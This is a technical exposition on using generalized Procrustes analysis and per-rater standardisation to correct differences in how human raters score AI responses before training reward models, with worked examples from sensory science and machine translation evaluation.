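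Ten Berge's version fits each table to the sum of all the other tables, and updates that sum before moving on to the next rater. Ten Berge reports that S. Haven compared the two versions on 52 sets of tables. The new version always reached at least as much agreement as the older loop and needed fewer rotations on average. The improvement was substantial for random tables and smaller for real ones. Genstat offers both versions, according to VSNi's documentation.

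Ten Berge also gave a way to check how far a result might be from the best one. The developer aligns each pair of raters separately and adds up the singular values from all the pairs. No joint alignment can achieve more agreement than this total, because aligning the pairs separately gives each one its own ideal rotation. In the two-rater example the limit is 8 + 2 = 10, which the swap achieves. Haven never found a gap of more than 4% between this limit and the agreement that ten Berge's version reached. A large gap would be a reason to try other starting points, though it would not prove that the loop had failed, since raters may disagree in ways that no joint alignment can reconcile.

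Ling (2021), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method*, explains that a complete guarantee is unlikely because finding the exact best set of rotations is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. But Ling proved that the ordinary loop finds the best alignment if the noise is low enough and the loop starts in the right place. To find that starting place, the computer puts all the raters' tables side by side and runs a singular value decomposition on the combined table. It then takes as many leading directions as there are attributes and turns each rater's share of them into the nearest orthogonal matrix.

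Ling's proof does not cover scaling factors, and it assumes that every table is a rotated copy of one true table with random noise added. That assumption fails if the panel includes someone like Ella, who really does disagree with the others. A developer should therefore run the loop from Ling's starting point and from several others, such as by putting a different rater first each time, and keep the result with the smallest residual. With only a few attributes, the extra runs take almost no computing time.

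### Gower's beef carcasses

In Gower's example, three judges scored nine beef carcasses on seven characteristics by marking points on a line. Gower published all the scores, so they make a good test of how much each part of GPA contributes.

For each carcass, the analysis takes the squared distances from the three judges' points to their average. Over all nine carcasses, these add up to 39,147, which measures the judges' disagreement before any correction.

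| Step | Disagreement removed | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | 22,115 | 56% |
| Rotation and reflection | about 5,370 | 14% |
| Scaling | about 1,030 | 3% |
| Remaining | about 10,630 | 27% |

The judges differed mainly in their average scores, so centring removed most of the disagreement between them. Subtracting those averages does not require Procrustes analysis. On Gower's scale, where the three centred tables have a total sum of squares of 3, the residual was 0.959 after centring, 0.657 after rotation and 0.599 after scaling.

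Two labels are swapped in Gower's summary table, which gives the sum of squares between judges as 53,255 and the sum within judges as 22,115. Recalculating from the scores gives 22,115 for the differences between the judges' averages and 53,255 for the variation of each judge's scores around that judge's own averages. Centring therefore contributed less than the printed table suggests, though still more than half of the possible reduction.

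The other correction concerns the scaling factors. The analysis applied factors of about 1.07, 1.22 and 0.83, but Gower printed their square roots, 1.034, 1.105 and 0.913, and concluded that there was little evidence of the judges using different ranges. The ranges did differ, as the standard deviation of judge 3's centred scores was almost one and a half times that of judge 2's. But removing that difference reduced the disagreement by only 3%, because most of the disagreement left by then was about the carcasses themselves.

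The rotation's 14% is harder to interpret because rotation would have removed some disagreement even from random scores. With seven characteristics, each judge's rotation has 21 angles, and the analysis fitted them to only nine carcasses. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) examines this problem.

The residuals also show which carcasses the judges disagreed about most. Carcass 5 had the largest residual, 0.129 of the final total of 0.599. On the first characteristic, the judges had given it 37, 20 and 75. Carcass 8 had a residual of only 0.032, although it lay further from the average than any other carcass, so the judges agreed that it was unusual. A developer could use the same breakdown to find responses that raters should discuss or score again.

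The analysis took seven rounds with scaling and three without. Each scaling step reduced the residual by about 30% as much as the one before, so most of the extra rounds were spent slowly approaching the final scaling factors. Ten Berge's formula would have found the best factors for the current rotations in a single calculation.

### Settings to choose

Software for GPA differs in its defaults, and the choices can change the corrected scores more than the choice of algorithm does.

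Whether to allow reflections is the hardest setting to choose. *The Rigid Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation Problem* (ten Berge, 2006) points out that the best orthogonal fit may include a reflection, and that some applications allow only rigid rotation. To forbid reflections, the program checks the determinant of each *H<sub>k</sub>*, which is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. If it is −1, the program reverses the sign of the column of *U* for the smallest singular value and recalculates *H<sub>k</sub>*. This worsens the fit along the direction in which the rater and the consensus have least in common.

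Reflecting a rater's scores can be a correction or a serious mistake. Rater 2's swapped attributes needed a reflection, but GPA also used one to reverse Ella's helpfulness scores so that they fit Ana's. GPA has no setting that allows swaps but forbids reversing a single attribute, because both have a determinant of −1. Forbidding reflections would still allow a half-turn, which is a rotation that reverses two attributes at once.

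Inspecting the matrices is safer. If the consensus is still expressed in the original attributes, a diagonal entry of *H<sub>k</sub>* near 1 means the rater's attribute kept its meaning, and an entry near −1 means GPA reversed it. An entry near zero, with a large entry elsewhere in the row, means GPA swapped the attribute with another. A developer can then read some of that rater's scores and decide whether the correction is plausible. If raters scored only one attribute, reflections should always be off, because the only possible reflection reverses a dissenting rater's whole opinion.

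Andreella and Finos, who align brain scans, compromise between free rotation and none by adding a prior distribution that pulls each rotation towards one the analyst considers likely. For raters, the natural choice is no rotation, on the assumption that most people use the labels as intended. The analyst applies this prior by adding a constant to the diagonal of each rater's cross-product matrix before decomposing it. In the two-rater example, adding 3 leaves the swap in place, but adding 5 replaces it with a rotation of 31 degrees, which matches neither rater's view of the responses. A strong prior therefore protects against spurious rotations but can spoil a correction that the scores clearly support.

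Whether to scale should depend on why the raters' ranges differ. Dijksterhuis and Gower accept scaling when some raters use only part of the scale, provided they do so to roughly the same extent on all attributes. They deplore scaling just to make the fit look better. A single scaling factor per rater cannot help if someone spreads out their helpfulness scores but bunches their coherence scores, or if two raters both use the full range but one rarely goes near the ends. Genstat leaves scaling off by default.

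With two raters, scaling has the same effect as giving both tables the same sum of squares before the analysis. With three or more, the scaling factors also depend on how well each rater agrees with the others. A developer who wants only to equalise ranges can instead give every table the same sum of squares first and turn scaling off.

Adding columns of zeros lets GPA align tables of different widths. If one rater scored four attributes and another scored six, the developer adds two columns of zeros to the first rater's table. The four-dimensional points then sit inside a six-dimensional space, where GPA can tilt them to fit. Dijksterhuis and Gower argue that this has no harmful side effects, though some researchers have distrusted it, because the added columns contribute nothing to any distance. The main difficulty is that a rater who scored more attributes has a larger table for that reason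 alone. Dijksterhuis and Gower correct for this by dividing each rater's scores by the square root of the number of attributes that rater scored.

Attributes scored on different scales need rescaling before the analysis. MathWorks' *Procrustes Analysis* warns that the method is inaccurate when the columns have different scales. Suppose raters score helpfulness from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and coherence from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Helpfulness then contributes 625 times as much to the squared distances, so coherence has almost no effect on the GPA fit. Rotating a table by 10 degrees also changes the coherence score of a response one standard deviation above average on helpfulness by 3.5 points, although the coherence scale spans only 4 points.

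The remedy is to divide each attribute's scores by the same number for all raters, such as the length of its scale. Dividing by each rater's own standard deviation would remove more than the difference in units. In the two-rater example, GPA would still find the swap and separate B from C, but each rater's rectangle of points would become a square, which would no longer show that both raters put A closer to B than to C. With real scores, an attribute on which a rater saw hardly any difference between responses would also count as much as the others, although its scores might be mostly noise.

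Allowing only rotations, reflections and a uniform change of size is itself a setting, and a recent experiment shows when this restriction helps. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used GPA to align five language models' internal representations of the same texts. They allowed reflections, left scaling off, and stopped when a round changed the residual by less than 10<sup>−8</sup> or after 50 rounds. They then tested, on texts not used in the alignment, whether one model's point for a text lay closest to another model's point for the same text.

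In the models' final layers, this worked for 91% and 93% of texts in two separate sets, compared with 82% and 85% for unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models, which can stretch and shear the points as well as rotate them. In the middle layers, where the models resembled each other less, the unrestricted maps worked 56% to 67% of the time and GPA only 26% to 40%. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a rotation, which has far less freedom to fit the data, helps only where the models have converged. The same trade-off applies to raters. GPA's restrictions protect against fitting noise if raters see roughly the same differences between responses, but prevent a good fit if they don't.

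## Comparing the scaling factor with per-rater standardisation

Many feedback datasets have only one overall score for each response. With such data, GPA can only shift each rater's scores and multiply them by a scaling factor, which is also all that per-rater standardisation does. If all raters scored the same responses, the two methods make the same shifts and can differ only in the scaling factor.

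### What the scaling factor does to a single score

Let *z<sub>k</sub>* be rater *k*'s standardised scores for *N* responses, and let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the standard deviation of the raw scores. Multiplying the centred scores by the scaling factor ρ<sub>k</sub> is the same as multiplying the standardised scores by a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* = ρ<sub>k</sub>*s<sub>k</sub>*. The consensus of *K* raters is therefore

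$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} w_k z_k$$

Standardisation amounts to setting every weight to 1. GPA chooses the weights, subject to Gower's condition on total size, which in these units requires their squares to add up to *K*. Under that condition, minimising the residual means maximising the sum of squares of the consensus:

$$\lVert c\rVert^2 = \frac{N}{K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} w_k w_l\, r_{kl}$$

Here *r<sub>kl</sub>* is the correlation between raters *k* and *l*. If *R* is the table of all these correlations, the best weights satisfy

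$$R\,w = \lambda w$$

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *R*. In other words, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the raters' correlation matrix. Ten Berge's formula gives the same result, because with one attribute the similarity between two raters is their ordinary correlation.

Each line of this equation makes a rater's weight proportional to that rater's correlation with the consensus. GPA equalises the raters' spreads, as standardisation does, and then gives more weight to raters who agree more closely with the consensus. The ratio λ/*K* is the share of the variation in the aligned scores that the consensus accounts for.

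With two raters the second part disappears, as Gower proved. Correlation is symmetric, so neither rater can agree with the consensus more than the other, and their weights are equal whether they correlate at 0.9 or 0.1. With three or more raters, the weights are equal if all the correlations are positive and each rater's correlations have the same sum.

### Three raters and a dissenter

The table gives invented scores for four responses. The first three raters broadly agree, although rater 2 uses a narrow range and rater 3 swaps the middle two responses. Rater 4 ranks the responses in the opposite order.

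| Rater | Scores for responses 1–4 | Standard deviation | GPA weight, raters 1–3 | GPA weight, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.24 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 3, 7 | 2.24 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2.24 | – | −1.03 |

Raters 1 and 2 correlate perfectly, and each correlates at 0.8 with rater 3. The largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 2.74, so the consensus accounts for 91% of the variation. The next table compares the consensus with the plain average of the standardised scores.

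| Response | Standardised average, raters 1–3 | GPA consensus, raters 1–3 | Standardised average, all four | GPA consensus, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.67 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 1.34 |

With three raters, the two methods barely differ. In an average of the raw scores, the gap between responses 2 and 3 is 3.7% of the gap between responses 1 and 4. Standardisation raises this percentage to 11.1% because it gives rater 2 as much weight as the others. GPA raises it to 12.3%. GPA's weights reduce the residual by just over 1% compared with equal weights.

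When rater 4 is added, the standardised average halves the gap between responses 1 and 4 and ties responses 2 and 3, which reflects the division in the panel. GPA instead multiplies rater 4's scores by a negative number, which turns them into a copy of rater 1's. The consensus now accounts for 93% of the variation, so by this measure agreement has increased, even though rater 4 completely disagrees with the panel. Rater 4 preferred response 2 to response 3, but adding rater 4's scores widened the gap in favour of response 3.

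Software can produce this result in two ways. If it allows reflections, it mirrors the dissenter's scores and reports an ordinary positive scaling factor, so users can't detect the mirroring from the factors alone. The standard Genstat procedure matches raters by "rotation/reflection of axes", according to VSNi, so it can do this even with scaling switched off. If the software forbids reflections but uses ten Berge's formula, the factor is negative. With Gower's own update, the program would fail because it calculates the square of each new factor, and that square would be negative for rater 4.

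Forbidding both reflections and negative factors stops the reversal, but the best factor for rater 4 is then zero, so the consensus goes back to that of the first three raters. To keep rater 4's dissent, a developer has to standardise the scores and turn off both reflections and GPA's scaling, which leaves only standardisation when there is one attribute.

Before choosing a method, the developer should correlate each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores and read some of the responses scored by anyone whose correlation is negative. Those scores should be reversed if the rater thought 1 was the top mark, but not if the rater holds a minority opinion.

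Weak agreement can cause the same trouble by chance. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined raters who had all scored the same 100 or so translated sentences from 0 to 100. Among 17 raters of English-to-Japanese translations, the median correlation between two raters was only 0.27, and the lowest was −0.21. A correlation from that many sentences has a standard error of about 0.1, so if a rater's agreement with the rest is close to zero, GPA could give that rater a small positive or negative weight largely by chance.

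### When weighting by agreement helps

In larger panels the weights can differ a lot. Suppose nine raters correlate at 0.6 with one another and a tenth correlates at 0.2 with each of them. GPA gives each of the nine a weight of 1.05 and the tenth a weight of 0.39.

That is reasonable if the tenth rater is careless. Gower's equations make each scaling factor proportional to the slope of a regression of the consensus on that rater's scores. The slope is the average rise in the consensus when the rater's score rises by one point. GPA therefore replaces a rater's score with the best straight-line prediction of the consensus from it, apart from a constant shared by all raters.

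Standardisation divides each rater's scores by their standard deviation, which includes random error as well as real differences between responses. Suppose real differences give the scores of two raters on a large panel a standard deviation of 20, but their random errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20. Their scores have total standard deviations of 22.4 and 28.3. After standardisation, a real difference between two responses is 21% smaller in the noisier rater's scores than in the other's. GPA makes it about 38% smaller, which limits how far the noisier rater's errors can mislead a reward model. However, GPA estimates error from disagreement, so it shrinks the scores of a careful rater with a minority opinion just as much.

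Romano (2008), in *Correcting for different use of the scale*, compared standardisation, ten Berge's scaling and an "assessor model", which estimates each person's use of the scale statistically. The data were 12 assessors' scores for 14 cheeses on 12 attributes. Romano concluded that standardisation estimates scaling properly only under quite restrictive assumptions, and that the other two methods work in more situations.

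The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks. Smilde and Næs explain in *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* that the comparison judged each correction by how much it raised the F-value for the cheeses, a measure of how clearly the products differ relative to the leftover variation. They point out that this is legitimate only if all the methods would produce the same distribution of F-values when the products do not differ. A correction that uses agreement to set its weights is likely to raise measured agreement even in random data.

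### Raters who scored better or worse responses

As the example of Ben's poor batch showed, subtracting a rater's overall average removes differences between responses along with severity.

The clearest evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference where researchers use people's scores to rank machine translation systems. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) illustrates the problem with three small batches. In a batch with scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 standardises to 0. The same score becomes 0.39 in a batch with 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch with 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have judged that translation the same way each time, with its standardised score changing only because the batch also included a very bad or very good translation.

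Knowles then tested real rankings from 2018 to 2020. If standardisation removed only differences between raters, leaving one system out of the calculation would not change the order of the others. Knowles removed the human translations that raters had scored alongside the machine ones and standardised again. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings based on isolated sentences and in 18 of 25 based on sentences shown within documents. Removing the best system instead changed none of the isolated-sentence rankings and 17 of the document rankings.

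The difference arose because a batch of isolated sentences included nearly every system, whereas a batch of whole documents had room for only some. A system that often shared a batch with poor translations therefore gained from the comparison. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, but some affected the conclusions. In the 2020 English–German ranking, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 put the system AFRL significantly ahead of PROMT, while dividing them by 2 put PROMT significantly ahead, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

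GPA avoids this error only where raters have scored some of the same responses. Suppose two raters use the scale identically. One scores four responses 10, 20, 30 and 40. The other scores the last two of these and two better ones, giving 30, 40, 50 and 60. Standardisation turns the first rater's 30 into 0.45 and the second's into −1.34, though both scored the same response. The version of GPA for missing rows compares the raters only on the two shared responses, where they agree, so it transforms both raters' scores in the same way.

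A developer can get the same protection without GPA by taking each rater's mean and standard deviation from a common calibration set, as Knowles suggested. WMT collected such sets in 2022, and Knowles and Lo found that raters mostly used the scale the same way on the calibration set as in their later batches. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 further sentences, so a 100-sentence calibration set was about 11% of their work. For English–Chinese, the median was 3,600 further sentences, which put the share under 3%.

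Assigning work to raters carefully also reduces the need for any correction. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 assessments of translations from professional translators and used them to simulate thousands of smaller studies. They measured how often a repeat study preserved the direction of every significant difference in the first. For English–German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same rater assessed all the systems' translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely. Per-rater standardisation helped most when the work was badly distributed among raters, and Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly.

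Riley and colleagues' finding can be compatible with Knowles's, even though standardisation also does harm when documents are badly distributed among raters. As Riley and colleagues acknowledge, a procedure can give the same ranking every time and still be biased, and their measure would not detect the bias. Their simulations also assigned documents to raters at random, so over many documents each rater's share would be of similar quality. A developer who sends hard prompts to expert raters and easy ones to everyone else cannot rely on the shares being similar.

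### Raters with few scores

A mean and standard deviation calculated from a few scores are unreliable. For roughly normal scores with a standard deviation of 20, the mean of five scores has a standard error of about 9 points, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. With 50 scores, the errors are about 3 points and 10%. With only two scores, standardisation gives −1 and 1 whether the rater gave 70 and 72 or 10 and 90. If all of a rater's scores are the same, standardisation is undefined, and WMT discards such raters.

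Small batches cause a related problem. WMT sometimes standardised each batch separately, even when one person had scored several. Standardising all of a person's scores together cannot change their order, but standardising them batch by batch did so for some raters. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between a rater's raw and standardised scores stayed above 0.9 in most cases but fell as low as 0.76.

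Like per-rater standardisation, GPA is unreliable when a rater has scored only a few responses. Its weights do not help when a rater has given only two scores, because two pairs of unequal scores always correlate at exactly 1 or −1, so a careless rater can appear to agree perfectly. With several attributes, GPA also has to estimate a rotation from the same few responses. The usual remedy for sparse data is shrinkage, which Raj applies to each rater's slope and offset.

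### Coarse and skewed scales

Standardisation also leaves the shape of a rater's score distribution unchanged. Knowles and Lo found that these shapes differed greatly between raters given the same sentences and the same slider. One rater never scored below 52. Another's scores clustered near the slider's tick marks, with 53 sentences between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. That rater in effect reduced a 101-point scale to a few grades, and no shift or multiplier can recover the finer distinctions.

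A third rater used only the five values from 83 to 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.78, so standardisation turns one point on the slider into 1.3 standard deviations. A rater with a standard deviation of 20 would have to move the slider 26 points for the same effect. Knowles and Lo cite earlier work in which one point was about six pixels, so a slip of the mouse could make an average translation look excellent.

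GPA stretches this rater's scores too, though it would stretch them less if they correlated poorly with the consensus. Nothing else in GPA limits the effect of coarse or skewed scores. Knowles and Lo suggest using the median and interquartile range in place of the mean and standard deviation. This would reduce the influence of extreme scores on the correction, but it would not change the shape of the score distribution.

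### Standardisation and percentiles in recent projects

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QoNext*, used standardisation in a study of how speed, delays and answer quality affect people's satisfaction with AI responses. More than 70 people completed 292 sessions, each with 54 responses in random order, and rated the responses from 1 to 5 for overall impression, content and responsiveness. Guo and colleagues standardised each rater's scores separately for each attribute. They then excluded raters with standardised scores above 2 or below −2, and raters whose rank correlation with the group average was below 0.5.

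These exclusions removed 594 ratings, equal to 11 complete sessions. Guo and colleagues converted the remaining 15,174 ratings to a scale from 1 to 5 and averaged them into 1,020 scores, with about 15 ratings per score. They used these scores to train a model that predicts satisfaction.

The random order and the 54 responses per session make standardisation fairly safe here. The correlation rule is a cruder version of GPA's weights. A rater with a correlation of 0.51 counts fully and one with 0.49 doesn't count at all, whereas GPA would treat them almost alike. The rule also removes dissenting raters, but this is easier to notice than reversing their scores.

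In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rejected standardisation for a reward model that judges AI-written critiques of edited images. Five trained raters scored 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 for logicality, accuracy and usefulness. Chen and colleagues excluded one rater, who had given mostly high scores with hardly any variation. The other four raters' scores were far from normally distributed, which Chen and colleagues say violates an assumption of standardisation. Standardisation does not strictly require normally distributed scores, but raters' standardised scores are not comparable if their distributions have different shapes.

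They used percentiles instead. For each rater and each possible score *x*, they added the share of the rater's scores below *x* to half the share equal to *x*. They averaged these percentiles across the raters and converted the average to a position on the standard normal curve:

$$y = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k P'_k(x_k)\right)$$

Here *P′<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>k</sub>*) is the percentile for rater *k*'s score and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the effect on an invented lenient rater, considered alone.

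| Score | Share of the rater's scores | Percentile | Position on the normal curve | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.275 | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.10 | −1.28 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.03 | −1.88 | −2.68 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.005 | −2.58 | −3.80 |

Standardisation keeps all the steps equal, at 1.12. The percentile method makes the step from 4 to 5 the largest and moves the lowest scores closer to the middle, so a rare score of 1 has less influence on the reward model. It also accounts for raters who rarely give top marks. If a second rater gives a 5 to only 10% of critiques, that 5 has a percentile of 0.95. A critique with a 5 from both raters then has an average percentile of 0.825, which corresponds to a z-score of 0.93.

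Chen and colleagues call the method "slightly superior" to raw averages and standardisation in a test that left out one rater at a time, but they give no figures. Their reward model's predictions had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the corrected scores, which shows that a model can learn those scores. Chen and colleagues do not report training a model on standardised scores, so we cannot tell whether it would have learned less from them.

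Percentiles depend even more than standardisation on everyone scoring comparable responses, because they force all raters' scores into nearly the same distribution. That was safe for Chen and colleagues, whose four raters scored every critique. Percentiles also discard the size of the gaps between scores. A rater who scores three responses 10, 11 and 90 gets the same percentiles as one who scores them 10, 50 and 90. This matters less on a five-point scale, where scores contain little information about the size of gaps. Unlike GPA, percentiles never reverse a dissenting rater's scores, since a higher score always has a higher percentile.

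A developer could combine the two corrections by first converting each attribute to percentiles and normal positions, which would deal with coarse and skewed scales, and then using GPA only to look for rotations between attributes. Chen and colleagues' data would suit a test of this approach, because the same four raters scored every critique on three attributes. They plan to release the dataset, but a developer could run GPA on it only if it includes each rater's individual scores.

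## Aligning raters who use different words, and getting back to one reward

GPA can match raters who scored different attributes, which per-rater standardisation cannot do. Food scientists have long used GPA for this in free-choice profiling, where each taster makes up their own list of terms and scores every product on them. A. A. Williams and S. P. Langron introduced free-choice profiling in 1984 in a study of port wines. Dijksterhuis and Gower analysed a yoghurt panel that worked this way, with four to nine terms per person.

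GPA suits free-choice data because it needs only the distances between products to match. If two tasters both find two yoghurts alike and a third very different, their configurations have similar shapes, whatever words label the axes. Free-choice data cannot show which raters are harsh, because one person's mean for "creamy" can't be compared with another's mean for "sour".

### Reading terms off a shared map

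Grice and Assad (2009) introduce GPA to psychologists with an invented example in which two people, Joe and Mary, rate three breakfast cereals and an "ideal cereal" from −3 to +3. Joe chose the terms "sweet" and "crunchy", and Mary chose "expensive" and "healthy". The last two columns of the table, recalculated from the ratings, show how strongly each term correlates with the two principal axes of the consensus configuration.

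| Rater and term | A | B | C | Ideal | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe: sweet | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Joe: crunchy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.66 |
| Mary: expensive | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Mary: healthy | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

Joe and Mary both rate A and B as similar and C as close to the ideal. Joe's ratings separate the cereals mainly by sweetness and Mary's mainly by healthiness, so GPA rotates Joe's configuration until the two directions line up. Grice and Assad give the rotation as roughly 90 degrees, though the least-squares angle is 68 degrees. After the rotation, the consensus accounts for 99% of the variation.

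Axis 1 contains 96% of the variation in the consensus, and both "sweet" and "healthy" follow it almost perfectly. An analyst would conclude that Joe uses "sweet" the way Mary uses "healthy". Arnold and colleagues (2007), in *Biplots of free-choice profile data in generalized orthogonal Procrustes analysis*, make such matches visible by drawing each taster's terms onto the group's map of eight port wines.

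The match does not prove that Joe and Mary have the same quality in mind. Sweet cereals are seldom healthy, and two people can rank four cereals the same way for unrelated reasons. Dijksterhuis and Gower give a more extreme example, in which one person scores ten objects from 1 to 10 and another scores them from 10 to 1. The distances between the objects are identical, although the two people may hold opposite views.

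Raters can produce much the same map with their own terms as with shared ones. Grice and Assad had 19 high-school students rate 25 people at a summer academy, first on ten terms of their own and then on 20 standard descriptions of personality. The consensus accounted for 45% of the variation with private terms and 55% with standard ones, so the students agreed only moderately either way. But when Grice and Assad ran GPA on the two consensus configurations, the new consensus accounted for 97% of the variation. Two configurations always score at least 50% on this measure, so 97% is equivalent to a similarity of about 0.94 on ten Berge's scale.

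### When human feedback looks like this

Free-text comments are the most obvious counterpart to private terms, but they must be converted into configurations before GPA can align them. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), evaluators compared, rated and commented on AI-generated work. GPT-4o then sorted the comments into themes from a prepared codebook and recorded whether each remark was positive or negative. A developer could turn those labels into numbers, but if an evaluator doesn't mention coherence, that does not mean it was average. The codebook also gives everyone the same vocabulary, which removes the main reason for using GPA.

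Developers can use comments without building a map. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Training rewards them when their main arguments overlap with those in a person's critique. For both models tested, this worked better than rewarding only the correct verdict.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to free-choice profiling, because all participants labelled the same test scenarios and the analysis compared the features that mattered to each person. However, the labels were categories, and GPA would require each participant to score every scenario on each of their own features.

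A developer could collect such data by asking each rater to list about five things that make a response good, then score a calibration set on each one. This would help most when raters have expertise that no common rubric captures, such as when lawyers, nurses and teachers judge the same advice.

More often, raters share a fixed rubric but understand it differently. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Xiao and colleagues in which one judge's scores for coherence and relevance could correlate as strongly as different judges' scores for the same attribute. This is evidence that judges confuse attributes, but the cause may be a halo effect rather than a rotation, and rotating the scores cannot undo a halo effect.

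### Why rotating a fixed rubric is risky

Meyners, Kunert and Qannari (2000), in *Comparing Generalized Procrustes Analysis and STATIS*, argue for rotation even when all tasters use the same terms, because tasters may confuse bitterness with astringency or use "sweet" for a blend of several qualities. Their statistical model therefore applies a different rotation to the true scores for each taster, and also shifts and scales them.

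Dijksterhuis and Gower are warier of GPA when everyone scores the same attributes. Analysts can then compare the scores for each attribute directly, and GPA ignores some of that information. After removing the averages for raters and products, Dijksterhuis and Gower would rather analyse differences between means than rotate what is left, because they do not know how to interpret the rotations.

Raters who mix one attribute into their scores for another also seldom do so in a way that amounts to a rotation. Suppose that helpfulness, *h*, and verbosity, *v*, vary independently and by the same amount. Most raters let verbosity influence their helpfulness scores, which equal 0.8*h* + 0.6*v*, but score verbosity correctly, whereas a rotation would have changed both scores. One careful rater scores both attributes correctly and is the only one on the panel whose helpfulness scores are free of verbosity.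 If the consensus follows the majority, GPA rotates the careful rater's table by 18 degrees, which adds verbosity to the "corrected" helpfulness score, now 0.95*h* + 0.32*v*.

GPA does better if the careful raters are in the majority, but it still only spreads the error across both scores. The verbosity term in a careless rater's helpfulness score falls from 0.6*v* to 0.25*v*, while the verbosity score, which was correct, gains an error of 0.25*h*.

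When attributes are well defined, a developer should rotate a rater's scores only if there is independent evidence, such as the rater's own explanation, that the rater used the labels differently. Rotation is unavoidable when raters use private terms, because the columns have no shared meaning to preserve.

### A map with no better or worse end

A reward model needs one number for each response, with higher numbers meaning better responses. The consensus configuration has several coordinates for each response. Its axes have no fixed direction because turning or mirroring the whole map leaves the fit unchanged, as in the example of two raters with swapped attributes. The software that Grice and Assad used labels the axes "Dim_1", "Dim_2" and "Dim_3". In their checklist for analysts, Dijksterhuis and Gower introduce the naming of directions with "If you must" and leave it until last.

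Using the first principal axis as the reward would be a mistake, because it captures whatever responses differ in most, which may not be quality. In the study of students' own terms, the first axis ran from outgoing and talkative to shy and quiet, and accounted for 44% of the variation in the consensus. Niceness appeared only on the second axis, which accounted for 15%, so a score for good character based on the first axis would have rewarded being outgoing and talkative.

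AI responses could easily produce a similar map, since they vary greatly in length and raters notice it. If the first axis is length, a reward model trained on it could push the language model towards either longer or shorter answers, because the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary.

### Recovering a single reward

Food scientists face the same problem when they study which products people like, and they solve it with external preference mapping. According to a tutorial from XLSTAT, a maker of statistical software, the analyst first maps the products by their characteristics and then relates consumers' preferences to the map. GPA is one way to make the map. Analysts usually build it from a trained panel's descriptions. The Research Council of Norway lists a project that aimed to use consumers' own descriptions instead, which are cheaper, and to remove the consumers' biases with GPA.

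For human feedback, this means asking raters for an overall score and keeping that score out of GPA. If it went in, GPA could mix it with the other attributes and lose the one column whose direction is known. After the alignment, the developer regresses the average overall score of each response, *y<sub>i</sub>*, on its row of consensus coordinates, *c<sub>i</sub>*:

$$y_i = \alpha + c_i\,\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

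The reward model learns to predict the fitted value, α + *c<sub>i</sub>*β, as the reward. The arbitrary choice of axes doesn't affect this value. Rotating the map by a matrix *Q* changes the coordinates to *c<sub>i</sub>Q* and the coefficients to *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>β, so the fitted values stay the same. However, the developer should keep all the axes, since quality may lie along a minor one.

For a response that only rater *k* scored, the correction and the regression combine into one set of weights on that rater's own attributes:

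$$w_k = \rho_k H_k\,\beta$$

GPA followed by regression therefore amounts to predicting the panel's overall score from each rater's attributes, with the constraint that all raters' weights are rotated and rescaled copies of one another. This constraint helps if each rater has given few scores and the raters do see the same differences. If each rater has given many scores, a separate regression per rater would avoid the constraint and need no map.

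Once raters have given overall scores, a developer could also correct those scores and train on them directly. Using attributes instead is worthwhile if overall scores are noisy, because several attributes together may predict the panel's overall judgement better than one rater's overall score does. But this misses anything that influenced the judgement and was not among the attributes. Raters also differ in the spread of their overall scores, so a developer may want to standardise each rater's scores before averaging them.

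Without overall scores, a few preferences can determine the direction. The developer puts β into the Bradley-Terry model, so the chance of response *i* beating response *j* depends on (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>j</sub>*)β. If one axis clearly represents quality and only its sign is unknown, 15 choices by people who are right 80% of the time will give the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. Finding a direction among four axes takes more choices. If the responses vary equally along all four, and a response that is one standard deviation better wins 73% of the time, 100 choices between random pairs would give a reward that correlates with the true one at about 0.96.

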